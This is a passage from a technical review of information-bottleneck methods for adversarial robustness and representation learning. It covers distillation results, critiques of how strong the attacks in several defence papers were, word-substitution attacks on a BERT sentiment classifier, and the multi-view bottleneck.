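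More recent tests also show that reducing dependence on the input does little by itself to improve robustness. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) tested MID and BiDO, two privacy defences of this kind, on photographs of faces. Both had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 0.031. MID kept more than 88% accuracy under Square Attack alone, so relying on that attack would have greatly overstated its robustness.

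A more robust teacher doesn't always produce a more robust student. The ResNet-18 student reached 52.11% under AutoAttack with a teacher that scored 53.08%, and 51.96% with one that scored 64.25%. A larger student, Wide ResNet 34×10, did benefit from the stronger teacher, rising from 55.65% to 57.12%. The small network may lack the capacity to imitate the stronger teacher, whose architecture also differs more from its own.

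The larger student beat the 53.08% teacher, although both had the same architecture. Kuang and colleagues suggest that soft labels reduce overfitting, which would explain the student's better result without invoking compression.

### Two teachers

Like other adversarially trained networks, IBD students lose accuracy on clean images. In July 2026, Takahashi and colleagues tried to recover some of that accuracy by adding a second teacher trained only on clean images. In double distillation, the clean teacher supplies soft labels for clean images and the robust teacher supplies them for attacked images. The student matches only the robust teacher's features. In joint distillation, the student also matches the clean teacher's features on clean images.

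They trained the students in two ways. One applied weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to every trained part, including the attention module. The other exempted the attention module and the student's bias terms and used 20 PGD steps instead of ten during training. The CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 student, in per cent, were:

| Training | Method | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay on all parts | Original IBD | 83.25 | 51.81 |
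| | Double distillation | 84.08 | 51.69 |
| | Joint distillation | 84.02 | 51.89 |
| Same, without the attention module | Original IBD | 83.25 | 51.93 |
| | Double distillation | 84.38 | 51.22 |
| | Joint distillation | 84.04 | 51.36 |
| Attention module exempt from weight decay | Original IBD | 83.62 | 51.78 |
| | Double distillation | 84.37 | 51.40 |
| | Joint distillation | 84.38 | 51.39 |

With weight decay on all parts, the attention weights became almost equal within about a dozen passes over the data. Every student layer then had to match every teacher layer equally, so the attention module no longer selected anything. Removing it left the original method's clean accuracy unchanged and raised its AutoAttack accuracy by 0.12 points, or 12 test images. For double and joint distillation, Takahashi and colleagues' table shows that removing the module lowered accuracy on attacked images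 and slightly raised it on clean ones, although their text says both fell.

The paper reports no repeated seeds or error bars, so we can't rank the methods by their AutoAttack differences, which are all below 0.8 points. The gain in clean accuracy of about 0.8 points is more believable because it appears in both ways of training, at each of the three values of α tested, and on CIFAR-100, where joint distillation raised clean accuracy from 58.28% to 59.45%. For a student with about twice as many parameters, the gain was about one point. Training takes about 1.5 times as long.

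Takahashi and colleagues judge the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy by their harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), which is high only if both are high. They conclude that their methods consistently beat the original when each uses its best training setup. Under AutoAttack, joint distillation scores 64.16 and the original scores 63.96. But in their appendix, the original reaches 64.19 when α is 0.85 instead of 0.9, so this small change raises the score as much as adding a second teacher does.

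Larger gains in clean accuracy came with lower robustness. When the balance between the teachers was adjusted automatically during training, joint distillation reached 86.77% accuracy on clean images but only 47.14% under AutoAttack.

### Adversarial training as of 2026

The best AutoAttack accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, in a copy from April 2026, is 73.71% at 8/255. An ordinarily trained network on the same leaderboard has 0%. The top network is a Wide ResNet 94×16 from 2024 that trained on 300 million additional synthetic images, and its accuracy on clean images is 93.68%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first.

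The second entry shows that a high AutoAttack score can overstate robustness. It adds an operation called MeanSparse to the leading network, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 75.28%. An attack that replaced MeanSparse's gradient with a usable approximation lowered the accuracy to 73.10%, below that of the network without MeanSparse. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, invites such adaptive attacks so that developers don't just tune their defences to AutoAttack.

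Comparing IBD's 52.11% with 73.71% would be unfair, because the leading network is much larger and had far more data. The leaderboard also includes networks closer in size:

| Network | Method | Extra synthetic images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | IBD | none | 52.11% |
| ResNet-18 | adversarial training with better augmentation | none | 52.48% |
| ResNet-18, pre-activation version | adversarial training | 100 million | 58.50% |
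| Wide ResNet 34×10 | IBD with weight perturbation | none | 57.18% |
| Wide ResNet 34×10 | adversarial training for large budgets | none | 58.04% |
| Wide ResNet 94×16 | adversarial training | 300 million | 73.71% |

Kuang and colleagues trained their best Wide ResNet with weight perturbation, which also disturbs the network's weights during training. At both network sizes, adversarial training without a bottleneck term did slightly better than IBD on the same amount of data. With synthetic images, the small network scored about six points higher than the best result without them, roughly ten times the gain from feature matching in the 2023 experiments.

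## Other bottleneck defences and the attacks used to test them

When the student was trained without attacked images, IBD lost about half of its accuracy under AutoAttack. Other groups have still tried to get robustness mainly from the training objective, by changing what it penalises or rewards. Four studies from 2022 to October 2026 tested such a defence on images, and a fifth used attacked images only to observe training.

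### Changes to the objective

*Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* cites the 2021 retest as a reason for its work. It adds a penalty to VIB that is meant to separate an image's content from its style, such as the background or the camera angle. The method, CausalIB, treats the noise in the code as an instrumental variable, a statistical term for something that affects an outcome only through the cause under study. For each image it draws several codes and computes how much the output changes per unit of noise:

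wᵢ = (change in output caused by noise rᵢ) / rᵢ

It then adds λ Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖, summed over pairs of draws, to the VIB loss.

The derivation assumes a linear model whose output is w·x + v·s, where s is the style. Adding noise rᵢ to x changes the output by w·rᵢ, so the style cancels and every wᵢ equals w. The differences between the wᵢ are therefore zero for any w and v, even for a network that relies entirely on style. The penalty can only act on departures from linearity, which the model leaves out. The paper concedes that a linear model is too simple for deep networks.

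Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues (2024), in *Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning*, changed the predictive term. VIB's bound on that term includes the label entropy H(Y), which training ignores because it is constant. Their loss, VUB, puts a variable quantity in its place:

cross-entropy + β KL − min{ H(Y), average entropy of the predictions }

VUB rewards the classifier for being less certain. Weingarten and colleagues describe it as a tighter bound than VIB, but this holds only when H(Y) is dropped from the VIB loss. With ten equally common classes and fairly confident predictions, VUB might subtract 0.2 bits where the full VIB bound subtracts 3.3. The full bound is therefore at least as tight. Dropping H(Y) does not affect training because it is constant, so any benefit over VIB must come from the reward for uncertainty, which, as they point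 out, resembles an older penalty on overconfident predictions.

LaT-IB, from Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?*, deals with wrong training labels. A bottleneck keeps whatever predicts the labels it is given, including the errors. In one of their tests, with 50% random label noise on CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet-34 reached 79.4% accuracy and VIB stayed at 10%, the level of guessing. LaT-IB splits the code in two, with S for correct labels and T for wrong ones, and minimises

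−I(Y;S,T) + β I(X;S,T) + γ I(S;T|Y)

The new last term penalises overlap between the two codes. The training data does not mark which labels are wrong, so a selection step treats a label as probably correct if the network predicts it easily and the two encoders give similar codes.

Zha, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck*, replaced I(X;Z) with I(X;Z|Y) and gave each class a Gaussian with its own learned mean and variance. The objective is essentially CEB's, but its use in a spiking network, whose units communicate in all-or-nothing pulses, is new.

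The fifth study, *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025), concerns synergy, the information that inputs give only in combination. If Y is the exclusive-or of two fair bits, neither bit alone gives any information about Y, but together they determine it. The study replaces the compression term with the average information about the correct output given by single input features and by all the features but one. This penalises reliance on individual features.

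They argue that synergistic functions generalise better partly because their outputs carry less information about noise. One of their synthetic examples shows why low information about noise is a poor guide to robustness. The input is up to ten random bits, and a third of the time the noise sets one randomly chosen bit to 1. The most synergistic function is the parity of all the bits. Its output has zero mutual information with the noise, yet the noise changes it in one case out of six. The output of a function that copies the first of ten bits has some mutual information with the noise, but the noise changes it in only one case out of sixty. An attacker who may flip any one bit can always change the parity.

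Westphal and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST with a loss averaged over clean and FGSM images, at ε = 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0, and measured their compression term during training. The term stayed high at ε = 1.0 and fell quickly when training went well. They take this as a sign that the term tracks vulnerability to attack. However, FGSM at ε = 1.0 can turn any pixel fully black or white, and the networks trained on such images had trouble learning at all, so the term may simply have tracked that difficulty. The experiment did not test a defence, since they did not use the term as a training loss and report no robust accuracy for the finished networks.

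### How strong the tests were

| Study | Iterative attack | Restarts | AutoAttack | Gradients averaged over noise | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Causal Information Bottleneck* | PGD, 20 steps | not reported | yes, ε = 8/255 | not reported | 20-step Carlini-Wagner, described as adaptive |
| Weingarten and colleagues | Carlini-Wagner | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |
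| Westphal and colleagues | no defence tested | – | – | – | – |
| Huang and colleagues | none in the main text | none in the main text | none in the main text | none in the main text | none in the main text |
| Zha and colleagues | PGD and BIM, 7 steps | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |

The basic iterative method (BIM) is PGD started from the unaltered image instead of a random point. None of the four defence studies reports using restarts or averaged gradients, the two checks that had revealed weaknesses in earlier noisy defences.

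LaT-IB had the weakest test. Huang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10N, which is CIFAR-10 with labels from human annotators who made mistakes, and attacked with FGSM:

| Training labels | Method | No attack | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregated from several annotators | VIB | 86.11% | 52.33% | 43.18% | 36.63% |
| | LaT-IB | 94.17% | 69.38% | 60.66% | 49.64% |
| Worst available | VIB | 73.80% | 43.29% | 36.56% | 32.17% |
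| | LaT-IB | 87.95% | 64.36% | 54.18% | 43.91% |

LaT-IB's gain on clean images is large, and that is the test the method was designed for, but its attack results are doubtful. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.2 is more than six times the usual 8/255, at which the best network on RobustBench keeps 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. A network trained on faulty labels and no attacked images is very unlikely to keep 49.64% at the larger budget. The figure is probably this high because the attack's single long step overshoots. Huang and colleagues argue that LaT-IB should inherit VIB's robustness because it uses the same compression penalty, but VIB's robustness on MNIST disappeared under PGD with restarts.

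The comparison also includes pipelines that first clean the labels and then train VIB. These did much worse than LaT-IB under attack, but they were attacked in both stages, because the VIB network learned from the output of a label-cleaning network that was itself under attack. LaT-IB did not face this two-stage attack, so comparing it with plain VIB is fairer.

Weingarten and colleagues trained their classifiers on features from a frozen Inception V3 network, much as Alemi and colleagues had done. On ImageNet, with β = 0.01, the results were:

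| Classifier | Clean accuracy | FGSM success, ε = 0.1 | FGSM success, ε = 0.5 | Average L2 change, Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 77.2% | 68.9% | 67.7% | 788 |
| VIB | 72.8% | 53.5% | 62.0% | 3,318 |
| VUB | 75.0% | 57.6% | 64.3% | 1,564 |

A lower attack success rate and a larger L2 change mean more robustness. VUB recovered about half the accuracy that VIB had lost, but at this β it was easier to attack by all three measures. That fits the analysis of the bound, since penalizing confidence may improve accuracy without compressing the code further.

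Raising the budget from 0.1 to 0.5 made FGSM slightly less successful against the original, undefended network, and about a third of the attacks failed even at 0.5. On a 0-to-1 scale, a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any image uniformly grey, so almost every attack should succeed. An attack that fails this often without a defence can't show that VIB or VUB is robust. The stronger Carlini-Wagner attack covered only 1% of the validation images. The paper's table also gives the same average and spread, 3,318 ± 293, for VIB at β = 0.01 and β = 0.1, which looks like a copying error.

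CausalIB had the most thorough tests. On MNIST with ε = 50/255 (0.196), a small CausalIB network kept 53.71% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 41.84% for VIB. The retest had attacked VIB at nearly the same budget, 0.2, and restarts reduced its accuracy to zero. The two VIB networks were not identical, but restarts would probably remove most of the 41.84% as well, and there is no reason to assume that CausalIB's additional 12 points would survive them.

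For CIFAR-10 the budget was 8/255. Accuracies for AlexNet, an early image network, were:

| Method | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 88.06% | 0.12% | 0.0% |
| VIB | 91.93% | 22.81% | 18.60% |
| CausalIB | 91.76% | 35.89% | 28.7% |
| PGD training | 85.39% | 61.20% | not reported |

On a Wide ResNet, CausalIB reached 34.66% under AutoAttack and VIB reached 26.58%. These are the best AutoAttack results in the four studies, and they appear to contradict the 0% that Kuang and colleagues measured for CEB and HBaR without adversarial training.

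Noise is one possible reason for the difference. CausalIB and VIB draw their codes at random, and the paper doesn't report whether AutoAttack was run with averaged gradients or with the noise turned off. The PGD attack may also have been weak. It left the adversarially trained AlexNet with 61.20% accuracy, about ten points more than Kuang and colleagues found for an adversarially trained ResNet-18, a much more capable network. The paper doesn't give the PGD step size, which would help to explain this gap.

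CausalIB kept 95.10% accuracy under AutoAttack on MNIST, but this is weak evidence of near-immunity. The budget was again 8/255, less than a sixth of the PGD budget on the same dataset, and even the undefended network kept 56.01%.

### Passing a checklist

The CausalIB paper argues that its results are free of gradient obfuscation because they pass four checks:

1. Accuracy is higher under FGSM than under PGD.
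2. Accuracy is higher under black-box attacks than under white-box ones.
3. Accuracy is higher under a weak attack than under a strong one.
4. With an unlimited budget, accuracy falls to the level of guessing or to zero.

The third check repeats the first, since the weak attack is FGSM and the strong one is PGD. CausalIB barely passes the second check. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 36.02% under black-box PGD and 35.89% under white-box PGD, a gap far smaller than the variation between runs. The VIB network fails this check under FGSM, with 39.40% accuracy against the black-box attack and 41.89% against the white-box one. For the fourth check, the perturbation budget rose to 152/255, or about 0.6. That is enough to make every image grey, so almost any attack would pass.

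Passing all of these checks would still be weak evidence that a defence using noise is robust, because the checks compare attacks with one another, and noise can weaken all the gradient attacks together without changing their ranking. Popovic and colleagues' noisy network had passed a similar list of checks before attacks with averaged gradients removed its advantage.

Suppose that, for a given pixel, the noise in the gradient is twice as large as the true gradient. A single draw then gives the right sign 69% of the time, while the average of 20 draws gives it 99% of the time. FGSM uses only one draw, which weakens it badly. PGD draws new noise at each of its 20 steps, so some of the errors cancel and it still beats FGSM. This result passes the first check, although PGD is far weaker than it would be with averaged gradients.

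The black-box check can also pass for an irrelevant reason, because an attack built on a different network often fails to transfer. None of the four checks measures how many adversarial examples the attacks missed at 8/255, so passing them doesn't prove that the attack is reliable, although failing one is a warning.

An adaptive attack could fill that gap. Against CausalIB, it would average gradients over draws of the code and use restarts, and it might also replace the cross-entropy loss. The CausalIB paper's appendix instead reports results for a 20-iteration Carlini-Wagner attack, with no mention of adapting it to the defence. An undefended MNIST network kept 88.92% accuracy under that attack, whereas the full version reduced the accuracy of Alemi and colleagues' undefended network to zero. CausalIB's 96.55% accuracy under the short version is therefore very little evidence of robustness.

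### Spiking networks and borrowed gradients

The networks that Zha and colleagues trained raise a different problem with gradients. In a spiking neural network, each unit has a voltage that builds up from incoming pulses and leaks away over time:

Vₜ = τ Vₜ₋₁ + (weighted input pulses)

The unit emits a pulse only when Vₜ reaches a threshold. Such networks can run on special low-power chips because units use little energy when they are not emitting pulses. But the pulse is a step function of the voltage. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined, so ordinary gradient descent has no useful gradient to follow.

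The usual solution is a surrogate gradient. The network still emits all-or-nothing pulses when it computes its answer, but training calculates the gradient as if each step were a smooth ramp. Attackers can reasonably use the same method against a non-differentiable network, and a similar substitution lowered the score of MeanSparse on RobustBench. The risk is that the attack follows the gradient of a smoothed network, which differs from that of the network being tested.

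A small example shows how it can go wrong. Let two units have a threshold of 1, and let brightening a pixel raise both voltages by the same amount. Unit A is at 0.97, and a pulse from it adds 1 to the score of the correct class. Unit B is at 0.80, and a pulse from it subtracts 2. Take a common kind of surrogate, a triangle whose slope is 1 at the threshold and falls to 0 at a distance of 1. The surrogate gradient of the score is then

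1 × 0.97 − 2 × 0.80 = −0.63

Under the surrogate, brightening the pixel should lower the correct class's score. But within a budget of 8/255, only unit A can reach its threshold, so brightening raises the score by 1. The surrogate's prediction is wrong here because it smooths over a much larger distance than the attacker may use. The prediction would be correct for a change of 0.25, which makes both units fire and lowers the score by 1. In a deep network, such errors can build up from layer to layer and, because voltages carry over, from one time step to the next.

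Zha and colleagues attacked nine-layer networks with FGSM, PGD and BIM, all using surrogate gradients. With four time steps, the accuracies were:

| Dataset | Network | Clean | PGD, ε = 4/255 | PGD, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary spiking | 92.94% | 0.78% | 0.02% |
| | Conditional bottleneck | 89.69% | 47.58% | 26.65% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary spiking | 73.80% | 0.38% | 0.01% |
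| | Conditional bottleneck | 64.73% | 12.62% | 6.29% |

With eight time steps, the bottleneck network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was only 16.09%. It also lost nine points of accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images.

Unlike FGSM on ImageNet, the attack clearly works on ordinary spiking networks, but it may not work as well on the bottleneck networks. The penalty changes the voltages, and Zha and colleagues report that their networks fire less often in most layers. If more units sit far from their thresholds, where the surrogate slope is small or zero, the attack has less gradient information to use. A tester could try surrogates of several widths, which is a simple adaptive attack, or run Square Attack, which needs no slope. The attack also uses only seven steps and no restarts, so it could be made much stronger. Zha and colleagues don't claim to beat defences based on adversarial training.

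It is also unclear whether the conditional penalty matters. The attack tests compare the method with an ordinary network and a defence based on frequency encoding, but not with any other bottleneck. Other bottlenecks appear only in tests with random noise, where differences were small. Under the strongest Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 78.48% without a bottleneck, 81.44% with the standard one and 81.78% with the conditional one. When noise was in the units' voltages instead, stronger compression steadily lowered accuracy.

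### Attacks that swap words

An attacker has to replace whole words or letters in a text, because they can't be changed slightly the way pixels can. The changes should usually leave the text's meaning the same to a reader. Weingarten and colleagues tested VIB and VUB on IMDB film reviews, which the classifier had to label as positive or negative. As with the images, they kept a trained language model (BERT) fixed and trained a noisy bottleneck classifier on its output.

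They used two attacks that only query the classifier:

- DeepWordBug estimates how much each word matters to the prediction, then introduces small spelling changes into the most important ones. A misspelt word reaches BERT as a string of unfamiliar fragments.
- PWWS looks for the synonym of each word that most reduces the probability of the correct label. It ranks the words by that reduction and by how important each word is, and replaces them one at a time until the label flips.

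In one of the paper's examples, PWWS replaced "astounding" with "dumbfounding" in an enthusiastic review, and the original BERT classifier called the result negative.

The table shows how often the attacks succeeded on the first 200 test reviews, averaged over five training runs for the bottleneck classifiers.

| Classifier | β | Clean accuracy | DeepWordBug success | PWWS success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
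| Original BERT | – | 93.0% | 54.3% | 100% |
| VIB | 0.001 | 91.0% | 35.1% | 41.6% |
| VIB | 0.01 | 90.8% | 41.0% | 62.9% |
| VIB | 0.1 | 89.4% | 90.0% | 99.1% |
| VUB | 0.001 | 93.2% | 27.5% | 28.4% |
| VUB | 0.01 | 92.6% | 30.8% | 50.0% |
| VUB | 0.1 | 89.2% | 99.2% | 100% |

At β = 0.001, VUB cut the success rate of PWWS from 100% to 28.4% without losing clean accuracy. If that rate counts only reviews the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, the VUB classifier still labels about two thirds of all reviews correctly under attack. With 200 reviews, the margin of error is about ±6 points, so the gain over the original BERT is much too large to be chance.

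However, the effect of β is the opposite of what the bottleneck argument predicts. More compression made both methods easier to attack, and at β = 0.1 DeepWordBug did far better against them than against the original BERT. The weakest penalty tested gave the best result, but the experiments didn't include β = 0 or an ordinary classifier with the same extra layers and no noise. So the gain may come from the noise, the added layers or, in VUB's case, the reward for uncertainty. VIB on MNIST had also resisted the Carlini-Wagner attack with no penalty.

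Query-only attacks avoid one source of false robustness because they don't compute gradients, which can vanish or point the wrong way. The text results are therefore more believable than the FGSM results in the same paper.

But DeepWordBug and PWWS still need the output to respond to small edits. If a classifier is so confident that its probability rounds to 1 whichever word changes, every word looks equally unimportant and the ranking is arbitrary. Noise can also distort the ranking. Weingarten and colleagues used a single random code per prediction, so the same review gets a slightly different probability each time. If replacing a word lowers the probability by 0.02 but the noise typically shifts it by 0.05, the attack will often pick the wrong word. The attack could average several queries per word, but this would require many more queries.

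Noise can also help the attacker, as it may have done when the retest restarted PGD against VIB. If the classifier gets an edited review wrong in only 5% of noise draws, it still has a 92% chance of misclassifying that review at least once in 50 queries. Unless testers repeat each successful attack with new noise, they will find it hard to tell whether the reported success rates are too high or too low.

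PWWS also searches only a small fraction of the possible changes. A 200-word review with five synonyms for each word allows 1,000 single replacements but about 10¹⁵⁵ combinations. PWWS follows one path through these combinations, so it can miss two changes that work only together. An attacker who knows the weights could use gradients to choose promising combinations, then confirm them with queries. On images, the privacy defence MID resisted Square Attack but not the full AutoAttack, so a defence that resists a query-only attack may still fail against an attacker with more access.

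## Learning from two views without labels

The bottleneck defences so far all used labels, or a teacher trained on labels, to determine which information was superfluous. Federici, Dutta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck*, instead use a second view of the same object, such as a sketch that goes with a photo or another altered copy of the same picture. "Robust" in their title means that the code changes little between views, not that it resists an attacker, and their main experiments include no adversarial attack.

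### No compression is safe for every task

Federici and colleagues show that if a developer compresses a code before choosing a task, no compression is safe for every possible task. In the simplest case, the target is the whole input, so Y = X. Then I(Z;Y) = I(X;Z), and every bit the code loses about the input is also lost about the target. In the first two-bit example, a code that keeps only the label bit can't be used to tell whether the background is light or dark.

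They state a stronger theorem, that if one code holds less information about the input than another, there is a label about which the smaller code holds no information and the larger one holds some. They build this label from what the smaller code leaves out. That works if the smaller code is a fixed function of the input, but it can fail for noisy codes, which their method uses. For example, if the input is a single fair bit and the smaller code copies it with 10% random flips, any label that depends on the bit also depends, more weakly, on the code, so the label in the theorem doesn't exist. The weaker statement is still enough for their argument that, without an assumption about the task, a developer can't know which bits to drop.

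The β-VAE compresses images without using labels, so it can discard information needed to classify them. In an MNIST experiment, raising β from 0 to 8 cut the representation's information about the image from 12.5 to 3.0 nats and its information about the digit from 2.3 to 1.0 nats.

### What a second view adds

Let v₁ and v₂ be two views of an object and y its unknown label. The necessary assumption is mutual redundancy, which means that each view adds nothing about the label for someone who already has the other:

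I(y;v₁|v₂) = 0 and I(y;v₂|v₁) = 0

Two photos of a chair from different sides meet this condition if both clearly show a chair.

The first encoder computes its code z₁ from v₁ alone. The earlier split of I(X;Z) therefore applies again, with v₂ in the place of the label:

I(v₁;z₁) = I(v₁;z₁|v₂) + I(v₂;z₁)

The term I(v₁;z₁|v₂) measures the information that the code z₁ contains about its own view v₁ but that is missing from the other view v₂. Under mutual redundancy this information is superfluous, because v₁ adds nothing about the label y once v₂ is known, and z₁ can't add more than the view it came from: I(y;z₁|v₂) ≤ I(y;v₁|v₂) = 0.

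The term I(v₂;z₁) is the shared information, and a code that keeps all of it loses nothing about the label. Two inequalities are enough to prove this:

I(v₁;y|z₁) ≤ I(v₁;v₂|z₁) + I(v₁;y|v₂,z₁)

I(v₁;y|v₂,z₁) ≤ I(v₁;y|v₂)

The left side of the first line is the label information in v₁ that the code has lost. Together, the two lines show that this loss is at most the shared information missing from the code, I(v₁;v₂|z₁), plus the label information that only v₁ has, I(v₁;y|v₂). If both terms are zero, the code is sufficient for the label even though the encoder was trained without it. If v₁ has 0.1 bits of label information that v₂ lacks, a code that keeps everything shared loses at most 0.1 bits of the label information in v₁. If v₂ lacks more, the loss can be much larger.

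In a small example, each view consists of two fair bits. One is a label bit, the same in both views. The other is a style bit, which is independent for each view, such as the lighting of a photo or the line thickness of a sketch. Federici and colleagues minimise

I(v₁;z₁|v₂) − λ₁ I(v₂;z₁)

where λ₁ > 0 sets the value of shared information. With λ₁ = 1, the possible codes for the first view have these losses:

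| The code keeps | I(v₁;z₁) | I(v₂;z₁) | I(v₁;z₁\|v₂) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both bits | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| the label bit only | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| the style bit only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The label-only code has the lowest loss for every positive λ₁. Training needs no labels here because the label is the only thing the two views share.

If the views also shared a third bit, such as whether the object faces left or right, the best code would keep that too, because the loss can't distinguish a shared nuisance from a label. How much the method can compress therefore depends on how different the views are. If they are identical, I(v₁;z₁|v₂) is zero for every code, so nothing counts as superfluous. The best code then keeps the whole input, which is the aim of InfoMax, an older approach.

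At the other extreme, the views share only the label. A code that keeps only the shared information then contains only label information, as in the supervised bottleneck. If the second view is the label itself, the loss has the same two terms as CEB.

The theory doesn't extend directly to three views, because mutual redundancy isn't transitive. Suppose the views are three independent fair bits and y is the exclusive-or of the first and third. The first and second views are mutually redundant, as are the second and third, because neither pair gives any information about y. But the first and third are not mutually redundant, because together they determine y.

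### From the two terms to a loss

As with the earlier methods, the exact terms are intractable for images. Write p₁(z|v₁) for the first encoder's distribution of codes and p₂(z|v₂) for the second's. The superfluous part is

I(v₁;z₁|v₂) = E[log p₁(z₁|v₁) − log p₁(z₁|v₂)]

The difficult part is p₁(z|v₂), the distribution of the first encoder's codes for someone who sees only the second view. For a sketch of a cat, this means averaging over every photo that could go with it. The method puts the second encoder in its place, much as CEB put a learned q(z|y) in place of p(z|y):

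I(v₁;z₁|v₂) ≤ E[KL(p₁(z|v₁) ‖ p₂(z|v₂))]

The bound is too high by the average of KL(p₁(z|v₂) ‖ p₂(z|v₂)), so it is exact when the second encoder gives the right distribution.

A second bound handles the shared part. The code z₂ comes from v₂ alone, so by the data processing inequality it can't hold more information about z₁ than v₂ does:

I(v₂;z₁) ≥ I(z₁;z₂)

The gap is whatever v₂ reveals about z₁ that z₂ has dropped.

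The same two bounds apply to the second view, with its own weight λ₂. Averaging the losses for the two views turns the two KL terms into a symmetrised divergence:

D = ½ E[KL(p₁(z|v₁) ‖ p₂(z|v₂))] + ½ E[KL(p₂(z|v₂) ‖ p₁(z|v₁))]

The shared terms become −½(λ₁ + λ₂) I(z₁;z₂). Multiplying everything by β = 2/(λ₁ + λ₂) gives the final loss:

L = −I(z₁;z₂) + β D

As in VIB, a larger β means more compression, and the encoders output means and standard deviations, so D has a closed form. If all the standard deviations are 1, D is half the average squared distance between the two means, as in CEB and IBD, but here minimizing D pulls the codes of the two views towards each other. Giving every object the same code would reduce D to zero, but it would also reduce I(z₁;z₂) to zero.

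### Estimating the shared information

I(z₁;z₂) has no closed form, so the method estimates it from samples. As in the adversarial information bottleneck, an extra network learns to score true pairs above mismatched ones. Here that network is the critic C, and a true pair is two codes from the same object. Federici and colleagues tried two ways of turning the scores into an estimate.

InfoNCE asks the critic to find the true partner of z₁ among all B codes in a batch:

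E[ C(z₁,z₂) − log( (1/B) Σⱼ exp C(z₁,z₂ʲ) ) ]

This can never exceed log B, which is about 4.2 nats for a batch of 64. The other estimator, based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, scores each pair separately:

E_true[−ln(1 + e^(−C))] − E_mixed[ln(1 + e^C)]

It is the usual training score for a yes-or-no classifier, which here decides whether two codes belong together. The main results use this version because it worked better. The score rises as the codes become more dependent, but it is never above zero, so it is only trivially a lower bound on mutual information. With this estimator, β no longer sets an exact trade-off in nats.

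A training step goes as follows:

1. The program takes a batch of paired views.
2. Each encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every coordinate, and the program draws one code per view using the reparameterisation trick.
3. The critic scores the true pairs and the mismatched pairs, which gives the estimate of I(z₁;z₂).
4. The program computes D directly from the means and standard deviations.
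5. Gradient descent updates the encoders and the critic together to lower L.

The critic starts out random, so its first estimates are useless. A large β at this stage makes the encoders collapse to a single fixed code, so Federici and colleagues start with a tiny one. In the sketch experiment, β stayed at 10⁻⁴ for 10,000 steps, rose to 1 over the next 250,000 and stayed there until step 500,000. After training, a small classifier can learn the task from the codes and a few labels.

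### Making views by augmentation

With only one picture per object, a developer can make two views by randomly altering two copies of it. Federici and colleagues prove that the two views are mutually redundant if neither alteration removes any label information. Since both views come from the same distribution, one encoder can process both.

The alterations determine what the code discards. If each copy shifts the picture by a small random amount, the exact position differs between the copies and becomes superfluous. Handwriting style is not superfluous, because both copies share it. The choice of alterations therefore builds in knowledge of the task. For example, small rotations are harmless for digits, but a half turn makes a 6 look like a 9.

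The choice also limits what kind of robustness to expect. D is an average over random pairs of views, so a low value says little about perturbations that an attacker has searched for. (Some later methods use the attacked image itself as a second view.)

### Sketches and photo tags

The first experiment used Sketchy, a collection of photos and hand-drawn sketches in 125 classes. For each of 6,250 unseen sketches, the method ranked 73,002 photos by the distance between their codes and the sketch's code. A photo counted as correct if it belonged to the sketch's class.

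| Method | Mean average precision | Precision in the top 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-view bottleneck | 0.856 | 0.848 |
| Two-view bottleneck, 64-bit codes | 0.851 | 0.834 |
| GDH, 64-bit codes | 0.810 | not given |
| DSH, 64-bit codes | 0.711 | 0.866 |

Mean average precision is higher when correct photos are placed high throughout the ranking. The bottleneck method scored 0.046 higher than GDH, the best listed rival, and its lead was nearly as large with codes of equal size. An older method, DSH, was still better in the top 200. The bottleneck figures are averages over five splits, with standard deviations of at most 0.005, so the choice of test sketches is unlikely to explain the differences.

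However, this experiment did use labels. Each training pair consisted of a photo and a sketch chosen at random from the same class, so the pairing gave the encoders class information. A random photo of a cat and a random sketch of a cat share only their class, and in this extreme case the method becomes a supervised bottleneck. The encoders also worked on features from networks already trained to classify pictures. The result shows that the loss is good at aligning two kinds of picture, but it provides little evidence about learning without labels.

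With β = 0, which removes the KL term, the method scored 0.008, the same as random ranking. Nothing then forces the two encoders to use the same code for the same class, so the distance between two codes doesn't show whether their inputs share a class. Federici and colleagues, who include this score only for completeness, attribute most of the retrieval performance to the KL term because it aligns the two sets of codes as well as removing information.

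In the second experiment, the authors did train without class labels, using MIR-Flickr photos that users had tagged. One view of each photo was a list of 3,857 image measurements, and the other recorded which of the 2,000 most common tags it had. After training on about 750,000 pairs of views, they fitted a simple classifier for 38 topics to the codes of up to 10,000 labelled photos.

The bottleneck at its best setting, β = 10⁻³, did about as well as training with β = 0 when there were many labels, and better when there were few. Raising β to 1 greatly improved accuracy when labels were scarce, but slightly lowered it when all of them were available. The authors suspect that mutual redundancy didn't quite hold. For example, one photo with the topics "clouds", "sky" and "structures" had tags such as "colors", "centro" and "building", which don't mention the sky, so a strong penalty would remove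 the sky from the photo's code.

### How much information the MNIST codes kept

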